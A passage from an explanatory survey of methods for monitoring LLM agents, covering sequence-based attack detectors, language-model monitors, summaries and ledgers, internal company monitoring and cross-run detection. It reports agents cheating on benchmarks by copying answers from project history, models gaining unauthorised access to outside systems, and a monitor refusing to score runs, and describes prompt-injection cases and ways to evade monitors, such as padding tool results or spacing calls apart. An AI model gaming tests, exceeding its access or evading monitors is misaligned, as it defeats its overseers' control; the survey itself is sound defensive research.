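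One of their case studies shows that a path alone can't always distinguish an attack from normal work. An email assistant has one agent that classifies messages and another that replies to them. For a routine message, the normal path runs from the inbox to the classifier, then to the replying agent and out through the email tool. In the attack, a malicious email makes the assistant forward a dangerous link, and the path is exactly the same. He and colleagues acknowledge this and say their system has to rely on the content of the points and arrows. In their second case study, an agent read a file and then ran a malicious script that the file contained. He and colleagues report that the system detected the attacks in both studies, but they give no detection or false alarm rates, so the studies can't show how much the paths contributed.

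### Attack stages as hidden states

An attack may pass through stages that no log entry names. A hidden Markov model, one of the methods that researchers tried on system calls, can estimate these stages from the actions by treating them as its hidden states. If s is a sequence of hidden states and o the sequence of observations, their joint probability is

$$P(s, o) = \pi_{s_1} b_{s_1}(o_1) \prod_{t=2}^{n} a_{s_{t-1}s_t}\, b_{s_t}(o_t)$$

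Here π is the probability of each starting state, a the probability of moving from one state to another, and b the probability of an observation in a given state. *Deep Recurrent Hidden Markov Learning Framework for Multi-Stage Advanced Persistent Threat Prediction* (2026) describes the standard methods. The Viterbi algorithm finds the most likely sequence of states, the forward–backward algorithm computes the probability of each state at each step, and Baum–Welch training estimates the model's probabilities from data.

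To see how order matters, suppose an attack has two stages, gathering data and sending it out. A run starts in the gathering stage with probability 0.9. From there it is equally likely to stay or move on, and once in the sending stage, it stays there with probability 0.9. In the gathering stage, 80% of calls are reads and 20% are sends. These proportions are reversed in the sending stage.

| Stages | Probability with "read, send" | Probability with "send, read" |
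|---|---|---|
| Gathering, gathering | 0.072 | 0.072 |
| Gathering, sending out | 0.288 | 0.018 |
| Sending out, gathering | 0.0004 | 0.0064 |
| Sending out, sending out | 0.0144 | 0.0144 |

The most likely explanation for "read, send" is that the agent moved from gathering to sending out, with 77% of the total probability. The most likely explanation for "send, read" is that the agent was gathering throughout, with 65%. The difference comes entirely from the probabilities of starting in each stage and moving between stages. If every step had the same stage probabilities regardless of the previous stage, the model would give both orders the same total probability and would label each call using only that call's features.

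Narayan, Jyoti and Singh (2026), in *ChainWatch*, propose such a model for agents that use the Model Context Protocol. Its six hidden states are reconnaissance, trust building, injection of malicious instructions, escalation, lateral movement (spreading to other servers or agents) and exfiltration, which means sending data out. The monitor would sit between the agent and its tools and describe each call with 20 numbers:

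- five for the kind of action, such as reading, writing or using the network
- one for how sensitive the arguments are
- four for data flow, including whether the call carries data from an earlier result
- three for timing
- seven for warning signs in the tool's output or definition, such as text that gives instructions

The model would turn these numbers into stages. Five rules would then examine the latest ten calls:

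| Pattern | Response |
|---|---|
| Reconnaissance directly followed by access to sensitive data | Warning |
| Sensitive data flows involving two or more servers | Warning |
| A read at a late stage, then a network call carrying that data within five steps | Block |
| A jump of two or more stages | Warning |
| A change to configuration at stage four or later | Block |

Suppose the office agent lists the customer files, reads one customer's bank details and sends a message outside the company. The next table gives plausible stages for two orders of these calls. In the harmful order, the message contains the bank details.

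| Call | Harmful order | Stage | Harmless order | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | List the files | Reconnaissance | Send a routine message | Trust building |
| 2 | Read the bank details | Escalation | List the files | Reconnaissance |
| 3 | Send them outside | Exfiltration | Read the bank details | Escalation |

In the harmful order, the second call would trigger two warnings, and the monitor would block the third call. In the harmless order, the agent would trigger the same two warnings when it read the file, but the monitor wouldn't block any calls. An office agent that normally finds and opens customer files could trigger these warnings in almost every run.

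The rule that blocks the message also relies on a data-flow feature. If the monitor can detect that a message carries sensitive data from an earlier read, that call alone provides most of the evidence needed. An attacker could avoid the rule by having the agent make five routine calls between the read and the message, putting them six steps apart.

ChainWatch is a design, and Narayan and colleagues have not measured its detection or false positive rates. They found no existing benchmark with suitable labelled sessions, so they traced five documented or illustrative attacks through the design by hand and assigned the feature values themselves. They have not yet estimated the probabilities of moving between stages, the part of the model that captures order.

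The hand tracing doesn't always follow the rules as written. In a banking scenario, the agent checks a balance, lists the payees, adds one and transfers money. The monitor blocks the transfer under the rule about late-stage reads, but the paper places the two reads at the first and second stages. In another scenario, only the rule about jumps applies, which should give a warning, yet the paper reports a critical alert. Running the design on recorded sessions would expose such errors.

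### Counts and sequences on the same runs

In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) audited eleven evaluations, including those of Trajectory Guard, TraceAegis, SentinelAgent and TrajAD. In test sets that mixed normal cases with attacks or anomalies, the attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the set. Six of the evaluations included no test on a second benchmark or source.

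The experiments that come closest to measuring how much the order of actions helps in monitoring agents used AgentDrift, a collection of 12,536 artificial runs in areas such as email, banking and medicine. One monitor was a logistic regression that received the number of calls to each tool and ten other features, such as run length and the length of the tools' results. The other was a GRU that received the same ten features and the tool names in order.

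| | Counts | Sequence |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.879 | 0.936 |
| True positive rate | 77.1% | 68.2% |
| False positive rate | 19.2% | 4.5% |
| Precision if 2% of runs are attacks | 7.6% | 23.8% |

The sequence model would raise 58 alarms per 1,000 runs instead of 203 but would miss more attacks. The AUROC difference of 0.057 is too large to be due to chance. But a neural network can also learn combinations of features that a logistic regression can't, such as two tools that are suspicious only when both occur in a run. Abbasi and colleagues didn't give the counts to a more flexible model or train the GRU on shuffled runs, so the difference may overstate the value of order.

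The advantage disappeared when the agent used unfamiliar tools. The researchers hid a growing share of the tool names during testing and compared four monitors. One used only the ten features, and another was a GRU trained with a fifth of the tool names replaced by "unknown".

| Monitor | AUROC with all names | AUROC with no names |
|---|---|---|
| Ten features only | 0.830 | 0.830 |
| Counts and features | 0.879 | 0.787 |
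| Sequence and features | 0.936 | 0.674 |
| Sequence and features, trained with missing names | 0.943 | 0.794 |

The ordinary GRU fell behind the count-based monitor when about half of the calls were to unknown tools, because its training data had contained none. Training it with missing tool names largely solved this problem. When every name is hidden, the sequence is just "unknown" repeated, with no order to read, so this test measures how much a monitor depends on familiar names.

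Both monitors also relied heavily on the length of tool results, which an attacker can control. In AgentDrift, attacked runs tended to have shorter tool results. When the researchers added 1,200 characters to the result that contained the attacker's instructions, the true positive rate fell from 77.1% to 3.3% for the count-based monitor and from 68.2% to zero for the GRU, which reads the tools in order.

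Neither monitor worked on another benchmark, AgentDojo, without retraining. The count-based monitor scored 0.473 and the GRU 0.513, no better than guessing. After training on other AgentDojo tasks, they scored 0.797 and 0.840. The GRU again scored higher, but the 95% intervals overlap (0.747 to 0.842 and 0.784 to 0.884).

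## Language models as readers of action logs

In the AgentDrift tests, the monitor that read tool names in order lost its advantage over action counts when about half of the agent's calls went to unfamiliar tools. A language model depends less on having seen a tool before, because tool names and arguments are mostly ordinary words. It can also judge whether the order of actions suits the task when nobody has written a rule for that order. But in long logs, language models can lose track of the facts they need for this judgement.

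### From log to suspicion score

A language-model monitor reads the task, the ordered log and sometimes the agent's reasoning, and gives the run a suspicion score. In *Back to Basics*, the aim is to catch as many harmful runs as possible while keeping the false positive rate at or below a limit α. If M is the monitor, x the task, T the log it receives and q the threshold, this means

$$\max_M \Pr[M(x,T) > q \mid \text{harmful}] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Pr[M(x,T) > q \mid \text{harmless}] \le \alpha$$

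To set the threshold, researchers score a set of harmless runs and pick a value that only a share α of them exceed. *Back to Basics* scored 620 harmless runs from 0 to 100 and set α at 5%, so about 31 runs scored above the threshold. With a sample of this size, the true false positive rate could plausibly be between 3.5% and 7%.

A score of 70 doesn't mean a 70% chance of harm. A monitor that gives most harmless runs a 30 can work as well as one that gives them a 5, as long as harmful runs score higher. The company therefore has to recheck the threshold whenever it changes the monitor's model or prompt, or the agent's work.

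Some monitors score runs from 1 to 5, which allows only four useful thresholds. If 3% of harmless runs score 5 and 12% score at least 4, no threshold gives a false positive rate of 5%. Averaging several scores for the same run produces a finer scale and reduces random variation. In *Back to Basics*, averaging five scores from the model that gave the final verdict raised the share of harmful runs caught from 51% to 60% with Qwen3.6-Flash and from 43% to 49% with GPT-5.4-mini, with false positives limited to 5% of harmless runs.

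The agent's reasoning can reveal plans that its actions don't show, such as paying now and asking for approval later. But if developers reward a model for reasoning that looks good, it may learn to leave such plans out. OpenAI therefore tries not to grade models' reasoning during reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its successes. The company disclosed that it had accidentally graded the reasoning of several models, including GPT-5.4 mini. It found no clear evidence that this made the reasoning less useful to monitors, but couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure.

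### What reading the text adds

Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Paranoid Monitors*, tested language-model monitors on an agent that reads a user's emails to find out how much she owes her friends and then pays them. They created four kinds of violation:

| Violation | What the agent should do | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Misspelt address | Pay "jake.thompson" | Pays "jake.thompsom" |
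| Wrong person | Pay the logistics lead, who is Jake according to a file | Pays Olivia |
| Split payment | Not make a prohibited transfer of $9,500 | Makes three transfers of $3,100 with harmless messages in between |
| Wrong budget | Pay only for the resort | Spends $500 from the dining budget |

A count-based monitor might catch the split payment from the number of transfers. The other three violations can have the same event types in the same order as a proper run. To find them, a monitor has to compare a payment's arguments with text elsewhere in the log, possibly hundreds of lines earlier.

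A language model can also allow for exceptions. Suppose the finance manager emails the office agent to pay small refunds immediately this week and request approval on Friday. A fixed rule would flag every such payment, while a language model could read the email and allow them. However, the model may also accept an exception that the agent invented.

A monitor that can read the text doesn't necessarily reach a better verdict. In the study of false successes, the best language-model judge found hardly more of them than random flagging would have. In Advani's tests, a small trained monitor nearly matched the best judge in a fraction of the time.

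*Monitoring LLM Agents for Sequentially Contextual Harm*, a 2025 workshop paper, describes an early test of how well language models combine evidence from several steps. The test used 50 harmful tasks, including fraud and harassment, each split into subtasks that looked harmless. This made agents much less likely to refuse. In one example, GPT-4o's refusal rate fell from 50% to 10%. When language models read the subtasks and judged whether the overall aim was malicious, they were right up to 86% of the time.

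This was less accurate than judging the original harmful instruction, and adding unrelated harmless subtasks made the monitors much worse. Even 86% would be too low for routine use, because if the monitor made errors equally often on harmful and harmless tasks, it would flag about one harmless task in seven. The result also doesn't show that the monitors used the order of the subtasks, because a set of subtasks can reveal a malicious aim in any order. Neither more capable models nor groups of monitors were reliably better. In *Back to Basics*, a stronger judge and averaged scores did help, but that test used newer models and a different method.

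### Why long logs are difficult

Yang and colleagues examined how a log's length affects the monitor. They padded runs with email and file searches until some exceeded 50,000 tokens, and placed the violation at the beginning, middle or end. Each harmful run had a counterpart without the violation. Seven Claude models, from Haiku 3.5 to Opus 4.5, scored each run on a scale of 1 to 5.

The main measure was the suspicion gap, the average score of the harmful runs minus that of the harmless ones. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 with an ordinary monitoring prompt, the gap shrank to almost zero in runs of more than 50,000 tokens. In runs over 30,000 tokens, monitors sometimes gave the harmless versions higher scores than the harmful ones. These models are now old, and newer ones may fail at quite different lengths.

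The gap doesn't reveal every problem with long logs. If a monitor gave every long run one extra point, the gap would stay the same, but a threshold chosen on short runs would flag many more harmless long runs. A company should therefore measure the false positive rate separately for short and long runs.

Some monitors also refused to give a score. When the run contained a split payment, Claude Haiku 4.5 refused in every run of up to 40,000 tokens and in at least 80% of the longer ones, apparently because it mistook the scoring request for a request to help launder money. A company that treats refusals as passes would miss all the split payments in those runs, and to treat refusals as alarms it would have to find out how often the monitor refuses to score harmless runs.

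None of the four violations depends on order, so the test measures how well monitors find and compare facts in a long log. Yang and colleagues rearranged each run's calls but kept their dependencies, such as checking the balance before sending money. Researchers could adapt this method to test order by breaking one dependency, such as by moving the balance check after the transfer. The action counts would stay the same, and longer versions of the log could put more steps between the two actions.

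### How splitting and summarising lose order

A monitor can handle a long log by scoring it in parts. Suppose each part has 50 steps and shares ten with the next. Any two actions at most ten steps apart will appear together in some part, but actions 50 or more steps apart never will. If the office agent receives approval at step 20 and pays at step 90, no part will contain both the approval and the payment. The monitor may then raise a false alarm. If it instead assumes that an earlier part contained the approval, it may miss payments that had none.

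The monitor can pass notes from one part of the log to the next, but it has to write them before reading the later parts that determine which facts matter. When the rule is known in advance, the note can be very short. For the rule against deploying code that has changed since its last review, the note only needs a yes or no for whether the code has changed since then.

Another way is to summarise the log and judge the summary. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used this method to study how agents' behaviour changed during training. A language model reduced each run from about 50,000 tokens to about 10,000, then combined each group of 36 summaries into one of about 10,000 tokens. This left an average of about 280 tokens per run, or roughly 200 words. Claude Opus 4.5 then read the 50 group summaries and suggested patterns. This may be enough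 to find broad trends, but 200 words can't record the order of hundreds of actions.

A summary can lose the order of actions even in a short run. For example, if the office agent also maintains the program that calculates refunds, another language model might summarise its work as "reviewed, edited and deployed the code" without making clear the order of those steps.

| Actual order | Allowed? | Is every action in the summary? |
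|---|---|---|
| Edit, review, deploy | Yes | Yes |
| Review, edit, deploy | No | Yes |
| Edit, review, edit, deploy | No | Yes, but it omits that there were two edits |

If the monitor treats the summary as an unordered list, it can't distinguish the allowed run from the others. If it assumes the verbs are in chronological order, it will flag all three runs, including the allowed one. The language model that wrote the summary removed the order of the actions, so the monitor can't distinguish the runs any better than one that receives only a set of event types.

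A chronological summary can still mislead. "Edited the code, had it reviewed and deployed it" correctly describes part of the last run but leaves out the second edit, which made the deployment a violation. The count vector would show two edits, so this summary contains less information than the counts. A summary is also likely to omit a small correction made after a review because it seems unimportant.

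A more precise summary can preserve the order of actions. *From Robot Execution Traces to Monitoring Graphs* (2026) uses a language model to describe the conditions that should hold while a robot performs a task, either in one sentence or as a formula in temporal logic. For the office agent, a formula could specify that no edit came between the last review and the deployment. But the language model can write the wrong formula, and even a correct one preserves only the relations it includes.

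### Separating facts from judgement

Yang and colleagues proposed a ledger to help monitors read long logs. One language model reads the whole log and extracts the facts relevant to a particular kind of violation, under neutral instructions that don't ask whether anything is suspicious. Another receives only this ledger, checks it against the safety rules and gives a score. For the last run in the previous table, a useful ledger might be:

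| Step | Action | Version of the code |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Edit | Creates version 7 |
| 30 | Review | Approves version 7 |
| 41 | Edit | Creates version 8 |
| 55 | Deploy | Releases version 8 |

The judge can now detect that the agent deployed a version nobody had reviewed. It could do this from the version numbers even if the rows were in a different order. An ordinary program could also do this check, leaving only the extraction to a language model. But if the extraction omits step 41 and the version numbers, no judge can detect the violation from what is left.

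With the ledger, Claude Sonnet 4.5's suspicion gap stayed above 1.5 for most kinds of violation, even in runs longer than 50,000 tokens. In these long runs, all seven models improved at detecting payments from the wrong budget. The weakest, Claude Haiku 3.5, gained little on tasks that needed more complex reasoning. The neutral instructions also prevented refusals, but sometimes made split payments look so ordinary that the judge gave them low scores.

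The comparison gave the ledger an advantage. Yang and colleagues wrote instructions telling its first model what kind of fact to extract for each kind of violation, but gave the ordinary monitor one general prompt about suspicious behaviour. Giving the ordinary monitor the same information would show how much of the improvement came from separating facts from judgement.

### Linking distant steps

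The monitors in *Back to Basics* also work in two stages, but they copy parts of the log instead of rewriting them. An extractor reads the whole run and selects suspicious steps, which it keeps in order. An evaluator then reads those steps and gives the score. Before this process starts, other programs add three kinds of hint to the log:

- A provenance graph links steps that use the same file, software package or outside resource. For example, it can connect the creation of a script with its execution much later.
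- Security scanners flag passwords, private keys and suspicious code. One of them examines each step with the two before it, so it can detect combinations of nearby actions.
- A task contract lists what the user's request allows. A language model writes it from the request alone, and a program compares each action with it.

The researchers tested six inexpensive models on 1,037 attacks by Claude Opus 4.6. Claude had an ordinary system-administration task and a hidden harmful one, such as stealing passwords or weakening a firewall. The researchers chose attacks that were hard to detect and removed all Claude's reasoning.

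Adding the hints raised AUROC for all six monitors, by up to 0.21 for the weakest. At a false positive rate of 5%, five of the six also caught more attacks, with gains of up to 19 percentage points. Qwen3.6-Flash did well, catching 51.8% of attacks, but if one run in 1,000 were an attack, only about 1% of its alarms would be correct.

The researchers also examined 1,200 attacks that the monitors had missed without hints. In 621 of them, the monitor didn't notice the harmful action at all. In another 273 it described the action but accepted an innocent explanation, and in 272 it recognised the attack but gave too low a score. In the other 34, it found only some parts of an attack spread over several steps. With hints, the monitors caught about a quarter of the 1,200. They rarely overlooked the harmful action completely, but still often accepted an innocent explanation or gave too low a score.

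Replacing GPT-4.1-mini with a stronger model as the evaluator closed 84% to 91% of the AUROC gap between GPT-4.1-mini and a system that used the stronger model as both extractor and evaluator. Replacing only the extractor closed 21% of the gap in one case and none in the other. This suggests that many monitors need better judgement as well as better access to the relevant steps.

It is less clear that the links between distant steps helped. The researchers removed some of the hints and retested three monitors on 200 harmful and 200 harmless runs. The table shows the share of attacks caught at a 5% false positive rate.

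| Hints | GPT-4.1-mini | Qwen3.6-Flash | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| All hints | 18% | 51% | 43% |
| Without the provenance graph | 28% | 44% | 51% |
| Without the whole group of provenance hints | 18% | 43% | 32% |
| Without scanner flags | 20% | 48% | 42% |

Two of the three monitors did better without the graph. Removing all the provenance hints lowered the results for two monitors and left the third unchanged. With 200 harmless runs, only about ten determine the threshold, so several of these differences could be due to chance. The links also combine order with information about shared files, so even a clear benefit wouldn't show that order was responsible.

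TRACE, a monitor published in June 2026, also links evidence across distant steps. On the test data, its recall was 0.844 and its F1 was 0.713, which implies a precision of about 0.62, so nearly four in ten of its alarms were false. That proportion would be higher where harmful runs are rarer.

### Training a small model to recognise anomalies

A company can train a language model on labelled logs instead of improving its prompt. *OpenClawBench* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collected 31,264 runs in which agents based on six open-weight models attempted tasks from a standard test of tool use. Of the runs that completed the task correctly, 9.3% contained an anomaly, such as an unsupported decision or an ignored error.

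Several of the anomaly types concern the order of actions: writing to an outside system before checking the information sufficiently, making a change before resolving an important ambiguity, and continuing to riskier actions after an error. The office agent would fit the first type if it sent a customer a refund notice and only then checked whether the invoice was a duplicate.

The team fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B, a model with 12 billion parameters, and compared the result with the original model and the much stronger GPT-5.4. The test contained 2,646 runs, of which 14.8% were anomalous. The false positive rates in the table are calculated from the published figures.

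| Monitor | Recall | Precision | F1 | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B | 0.813 | 0.660 | 0.729 | About 7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.813 | 0.289 | 0.426 | About 35% |
| Original Gemma 3 12B | 0.813 | 0.241 | 0.372 | About 44% |

All three monitors found the same share of anomalies, so the improvement came entirely from fewer false alarms. The improvement also held for an agent not seen in training. When training excluded all runs by one of the six models, F1 on that model's runs was 0.767, compared with 0.793 after training on all six.

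Part of the advantage over GPT-5.4 came from learning what the labels meant. On 300 runs with human labels, adding a guide to the anomaly types raised F1 from 0.286 to 0.557 for GPT-5.4 and from 0.303 to 0.704 for another model, MiniMax-M3. These figures are uncertain because only 25 of the runs were anomalous, but they show that a monitor can raise many false alarms because it has not been told what counts as an anomaly.

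Another language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, wrote the labels used both to train the fine-tuned model and to score it in the main test. These labels matched the human verdict on 93.3% of the 300 runs, but calling every run normal would have matched it on 91.7%. Liu and colleagues also note that they used the main test set to choose the training schedule and the final version of the model, so the F1 of 0.729 may be too high.

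As in the TrajAD tests, every monitor read the steps in order, so the comparison measures the effect of training, not the effect of step order. The fine-tuned model also gives a label without a score, so a company can't lower the model's false positive rate by raising a threshold.

### How AI companies monitor their own agents

OpenAI used GPT-5.4 to monitor its internal coding agents, with access to everything each agent saw and did, including its reasoning. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that about 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts over five months and tens of millions of runs. That is at most about one in 10,000, and many of the alerts came from OpenAI's deliberate tests. The monitor also flagged every interaction that employees had reported separately, and others they hadn't. This is encouraging, but employees are most likely to report behaviour that is easy to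 notice, so the result doesn't show how much subtle harm the monitor missed.

Anthropic used a language model to search old transcripts after Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a first search of about 141,000 transcripts, which found three incidents. That search overlooked a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic discovered this while preparing transcripts for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and then found a fourth incident.

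Anthropic next searched about 481 million transcripts, first scanning them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million flagged transcripts, or 1.9% of the total. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

A scan for web addresses doesn't need information about order, because it finds an address wherever it appears in the transcript. The scan made the search practical by leaving Claude less than a fiftieth of the transcripts to read, but Claude could judge only those. Scanning first works well when every harmful run has to contain some recognisable sign. It would be less useful for finding payments made before approval, because nearly every payment run would pass the scan.

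Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) treats automated review of finished internal runs separately from measures that block actions, such as restricted environments and reviews of code changes. METR's *Updates* reports that outside testers spent three weeks on Anthropic's system and three weeks on OpenAI's, and found new weaknesses in both companies' monitoring.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) presents a pilot assessment comparing the risks from agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

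*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) later focused on Anthropic's argument that its models were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm. The reviewers agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and they gave less weight to the company's safeguards. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version of the report made them think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. They worked only from the company's internal report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or prevent its publication, but it made no redactions.

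## What totals reveal within a run and across many runs

Having a language model read an agent's log takes much more computation than counting the log's entries, and it doesn't always give a better verdict. In one test on failed runs, the number of steps was a better guide than a language-model judge. Totals across many runs can also reveal harm that no single log shows.

### Finding failed runs by their length

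A silent failure is a run in which the agent misses its goal but reports no error and ends with a fluent answer. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) looks for such failures in τ-bench, a benchmark where an agent serves simulated customers of an airline or a shop. τ-bench judges success by the final state of the database, not by the agent's own account of its work. The main collection has 660 runs by an agent based on Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, and only 64 of the runs succeeded. The table shows AUROCs for several ways of finding the failures.

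| Signal | All runs | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model judge | 0.433 | 0.417 | 0.521 |
| How far the text differs from that of successful runs | 0.551 | 0.694 | 0.612 |
| Transcript length | 0.640 | 0.740 | 0.456 |
| Number of steps | 0.716 | 0.769 | 0.585 |
| The agent's internal activity | 0.787 | 0.783 | 0.794 |

Transcript length and the number of steps don't depend on the order of an agent's actions. On airline tasks, failing agents worked longer before giving up, so a long run was a warning sign. On retail tasks, failing runs were slightly shorter than successful ones, and a monitor that treated length as suspicious did a little worse than guessing. A company would therefore have to check on its own runs whether length predicts failure, and whether failing runs are longer or shorter.

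These runs are failures, not malicious acts. In most of them the agent stopped while the goal was still reachable, often by handing the customer over to a person. Naagarajan and Streif replayed the 596 failures and found only 66 in which a step made the goal unreachable. Step counts can therefore help find agents that give up, but an agent that emails a customer's bank details to a stranger may take no more steps than usual.

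The judge, a Mistral model with 24 billion parameters, labelled 99% of the runs as failures. About 90% had in fact failed, so it could be right most of the time without distinguishing good runs from bad. The researchers therefore ranked the runs by the probability the model assigned to its verdict, which produced the AUROC of 0.433. The 95% interval is 0.358 to 0.501, so the ranking was at best about as good as chance. One likely reason is that a successful run can end with the same polite hand-over as a failed one, and the difference is visible only in the database.

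This is a result for one fairly small model with one prompt. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* also found weak judges on a newer version of the benchmark, where no pairing of the five judges and five prompts scored above 0.65. But the step-by-step judge in *trajectory-judge*, which distinguished every faulty run from its clean version, was an even smaller model. Its test used errors inserted into correct runs, which give a judge something definite to find, whereas the evidence that an agent gave up early is a missing step.

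### What does better than length

The best single signal came from inside the model. Just before each action, Naagarajan and Streif recorded the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. If h is this list of d numbers at step t, and μ and σ are the averages and standard deviations over successful runs, the step's score is

$$z_t = \frac{\lVert (h_t - \mu)/\sigma \rVert}{\sqrt{d}}$$

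The run's score is the highest step score. Rearranging the step scores wouldn't change it, but the order of actions can still affect it because each activation reflects everything the agent has read so far.

Some of this signal overlaps with transcript length, and adjusting for length lowered the AUROC from 0.787 to 0.679. Adding tool errors and the text signal raised the unadjusted figure to 0.813. The method needs access to the model's internals, which a company that rents a model usually lacks.

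The score also raises many false alarms. If the threshold were set to flag 10% of successful runs, 25% of the alarms would be correct if one run in twenty failed, and 6% if one in a hundred did. Naagarajan and Streif recommend using the score to decide which runs people review first.

A simple rule can also appear to work well when the task is to name the step where a run went wrong. On three groups of τ-bench runs, always naming the last step was right 67%, 88% and 96% of the time, better than every method that read the run. This is because the labels place an agent's error at the point where it gave up. In another group, where agents more often made harmful changes to the database, the same rule was right only 15% of the time.

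### Comparing groups of runs

A judge may also miss misbehaviour that its instructions don't describe. SWE-bench tests whether coding agents can fix known software faults. In some versions, the project's stored history included the later, correct fix, which agents could find with "git log" and copy. Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026), in *Hodoscope*, showed one such action to Claude Opus 4.6, which labelled it "a routine investigation step". The model identified the problem immediately after they described the shortcut. It had been given only the action, so this result doesn't show that it would have overlooked the copying in a full log.

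The tool Hodoscope looks for actions that are much more common in one group of runs than in others. The groups might be runs of different models on the same benchmark, or runs of one model on different tasks.

1. A language model summarises each action in two lines and leaves out details such as file names.
2. The tool turns the summaries into embeddings and places them on a map, where similar actions are close together.
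3. For each group, it estimates how densely the actions fill each part of the map, and subtracts the average density of the other groups.
4. A person reviews actions from the parts where the difference is largest, moving between different parts of the map.

For K groups, with f the density of a group at point p, the difference for group g is

$$\Delta_g(p) = f_g(p) - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{g' \neq g} f_{g'}(p)$$

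The researchers measured the average number of actions a person would have to review before reaching the first clear case of misbehaviour. One test used Commit0, where agents have to rewrite code that the benchmark has removed. Another used ImpossibleBench, whose tasks an agent can pass only by cheating.

| Benchmark | Share of actions that were clear misbehaviour | Hodoscope | Same method without comparing groups | Random order |
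|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit0 | 17.3% | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| SWE-bench | 3.3% | 3 | 4 | 29 |
| ImpossibleBench | 1.1% | 4 | 62 | 91 |

Comparing the groups made a large difference only on ImpossibleBench. On the other two benchmarks, starting with the most common kinds of action in the suspicious group worked almost as well. Still, the tool led to the discovery that Commit0 had also left the original code in the project's history, and that several models had copied it. After the benchmark's maintainers removed the history, the score of one model, MiniMax-M2.5, fell from 50.0% to 18.8%.

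Hodoscope treats each action and its result as a separate item and ignores where in the run the action occurred, so it would not reveal that one model tends to pay before it has approval. In effect, the tool compares counts of event types, but it derives those types from the text instead of using a fixed list.

It also needs a group for comparison, and it loses much of its advantage if all groups misbehave equally often. Misbehaviour in only one or two runs may be too rare to stand out on the map.

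A company can pass what it finds to a language-model monitor, though this doesn't always help. When Zhong and colleagues added six examples of cheating to a monitor's prompt, GPT-4o-mini's AUROC rose from 0.619 to 0.684. But GPT-5.4-mini caught only 58% of the cheating at a 5% false positive rate, down from 86%, perhaps because the examples made it focus on those patterns.

### Combining evidence across accounts

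A company can catch the earlier scheme of ten €490 payments from separate runs by limiting the total paid to each recipient, whatever the order of the runs. This works because all ten payments go to the same recipient. Runs are harder to connect when an attacker splits a task into different pieces and gives each to an agent under a different user account.

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a live monitor for this problem. "Stateful" means that it keeps information from earlier conversations. For each new request:

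1. An ordinary language-model monitor reads the conversation so far and gives it a suspicion score from 0 to 1.
2. The system turns the conversation into an embedding and assigns it to the most similar cluster of earlier conversations, or starts a new cluster.
3. If the request is suspicious enough, or the highest scores in the cluster add up to more than a threshold, the system collects the most suspicious conversations.
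4. A language model reads them together and decides whether to block the request.

Several moderate scores can therefore trigger a review even when none would alone. The researchers tested this on simulated traffic that mixed cyberattacks split across several requests with ordinary coding and web conversations. They counted an attack as caught if the monitor blocked any of its requests.

With 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, the stateful monitor caught 65.8% of attacks and wrongly blocked something in 1.47% of harmless conversations, or about 400 in a stream of 27,200. The ordinary monitor caught 55% at the same false positive rate. With only ten harmless conversations per harmful one, the stateful monitor caught 81% to 87% of attacks at false positive rates of 2.35% to 3.09%, while the ordinary one caught 75% at 2.72%. The stateful monitor took hardly any longer than the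 ordinary one on about 99% of requests, because it rarely needed to read several conversations together.

In another exercise, six testers spent two months trying to defeat the monitor. It was more likely to flag a harmful request when there was more related activity in other sessions. More activity within a single conversation also raised the chance of a flag, but only up to a few thousand tokens.

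A company can also search finished runs. *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces*, by Stein, Brown and colleagues, describes Meerkat, which looks for sets of runs that together break a rule written in ordinary language. Meerkat sorts similar runs into nested clusters and gives the clusters and logs to an agent, which investigates promising groups and scores each run.

One test split an attempt at biological misuse across six conversations and mixed them with about 600 harmless ones. Meerkat's average precision, which is high when the harmful conversations rank near the top, was 0.142. A monitor that judged each conversation separately scored close to zero. Meerkat did better than a random ranking, which would score about 0.01, but a reviewer would still have to read many harmless conversations. On ten cyberattack cases of the same size, Meerkat did no better than a simpler Bayesian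 monitor, with scores of 0.10 and 0.11.

Meerkat also found cheating in real test results. On CyBench, a set of hacking exercises, 16 of 464 successful runs involved cheating, about four times the rate in earlier estimates. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests work at the command line, the software around the top-ranked agent had given it files, and in two tasks these contained the exact answers. For every run that mentioned those files, the researchers substituted results from another agent using the same model, and the score fell from 81.8% to 71.7%. These findings show the value of searching many logs, but they don't show that combining logs was necessary, since the evidence in the published example is visible in one log.

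These methods ignore order to different degrees:

| Method | Can rearranging the actions within a run change the result? | Can rearranging the runs change the result? |
|---|---|---|
| Adding up payments by recipient | No | No |
| Hodoscope | No | No |
| Stateful monitor | Yes, because a language model reads each conversation in order | Yes, because clusters form as conversations arrive, although the sum of the scores ignores order |
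| Meerkat | Yes, because an agent reads the logs | Not in principle, because it looks for a set of runs |

Only the first two are truly count-based. The other two can catch a harmful order within a run, provided the language model notices it.

### A cheap screen before a closer reading

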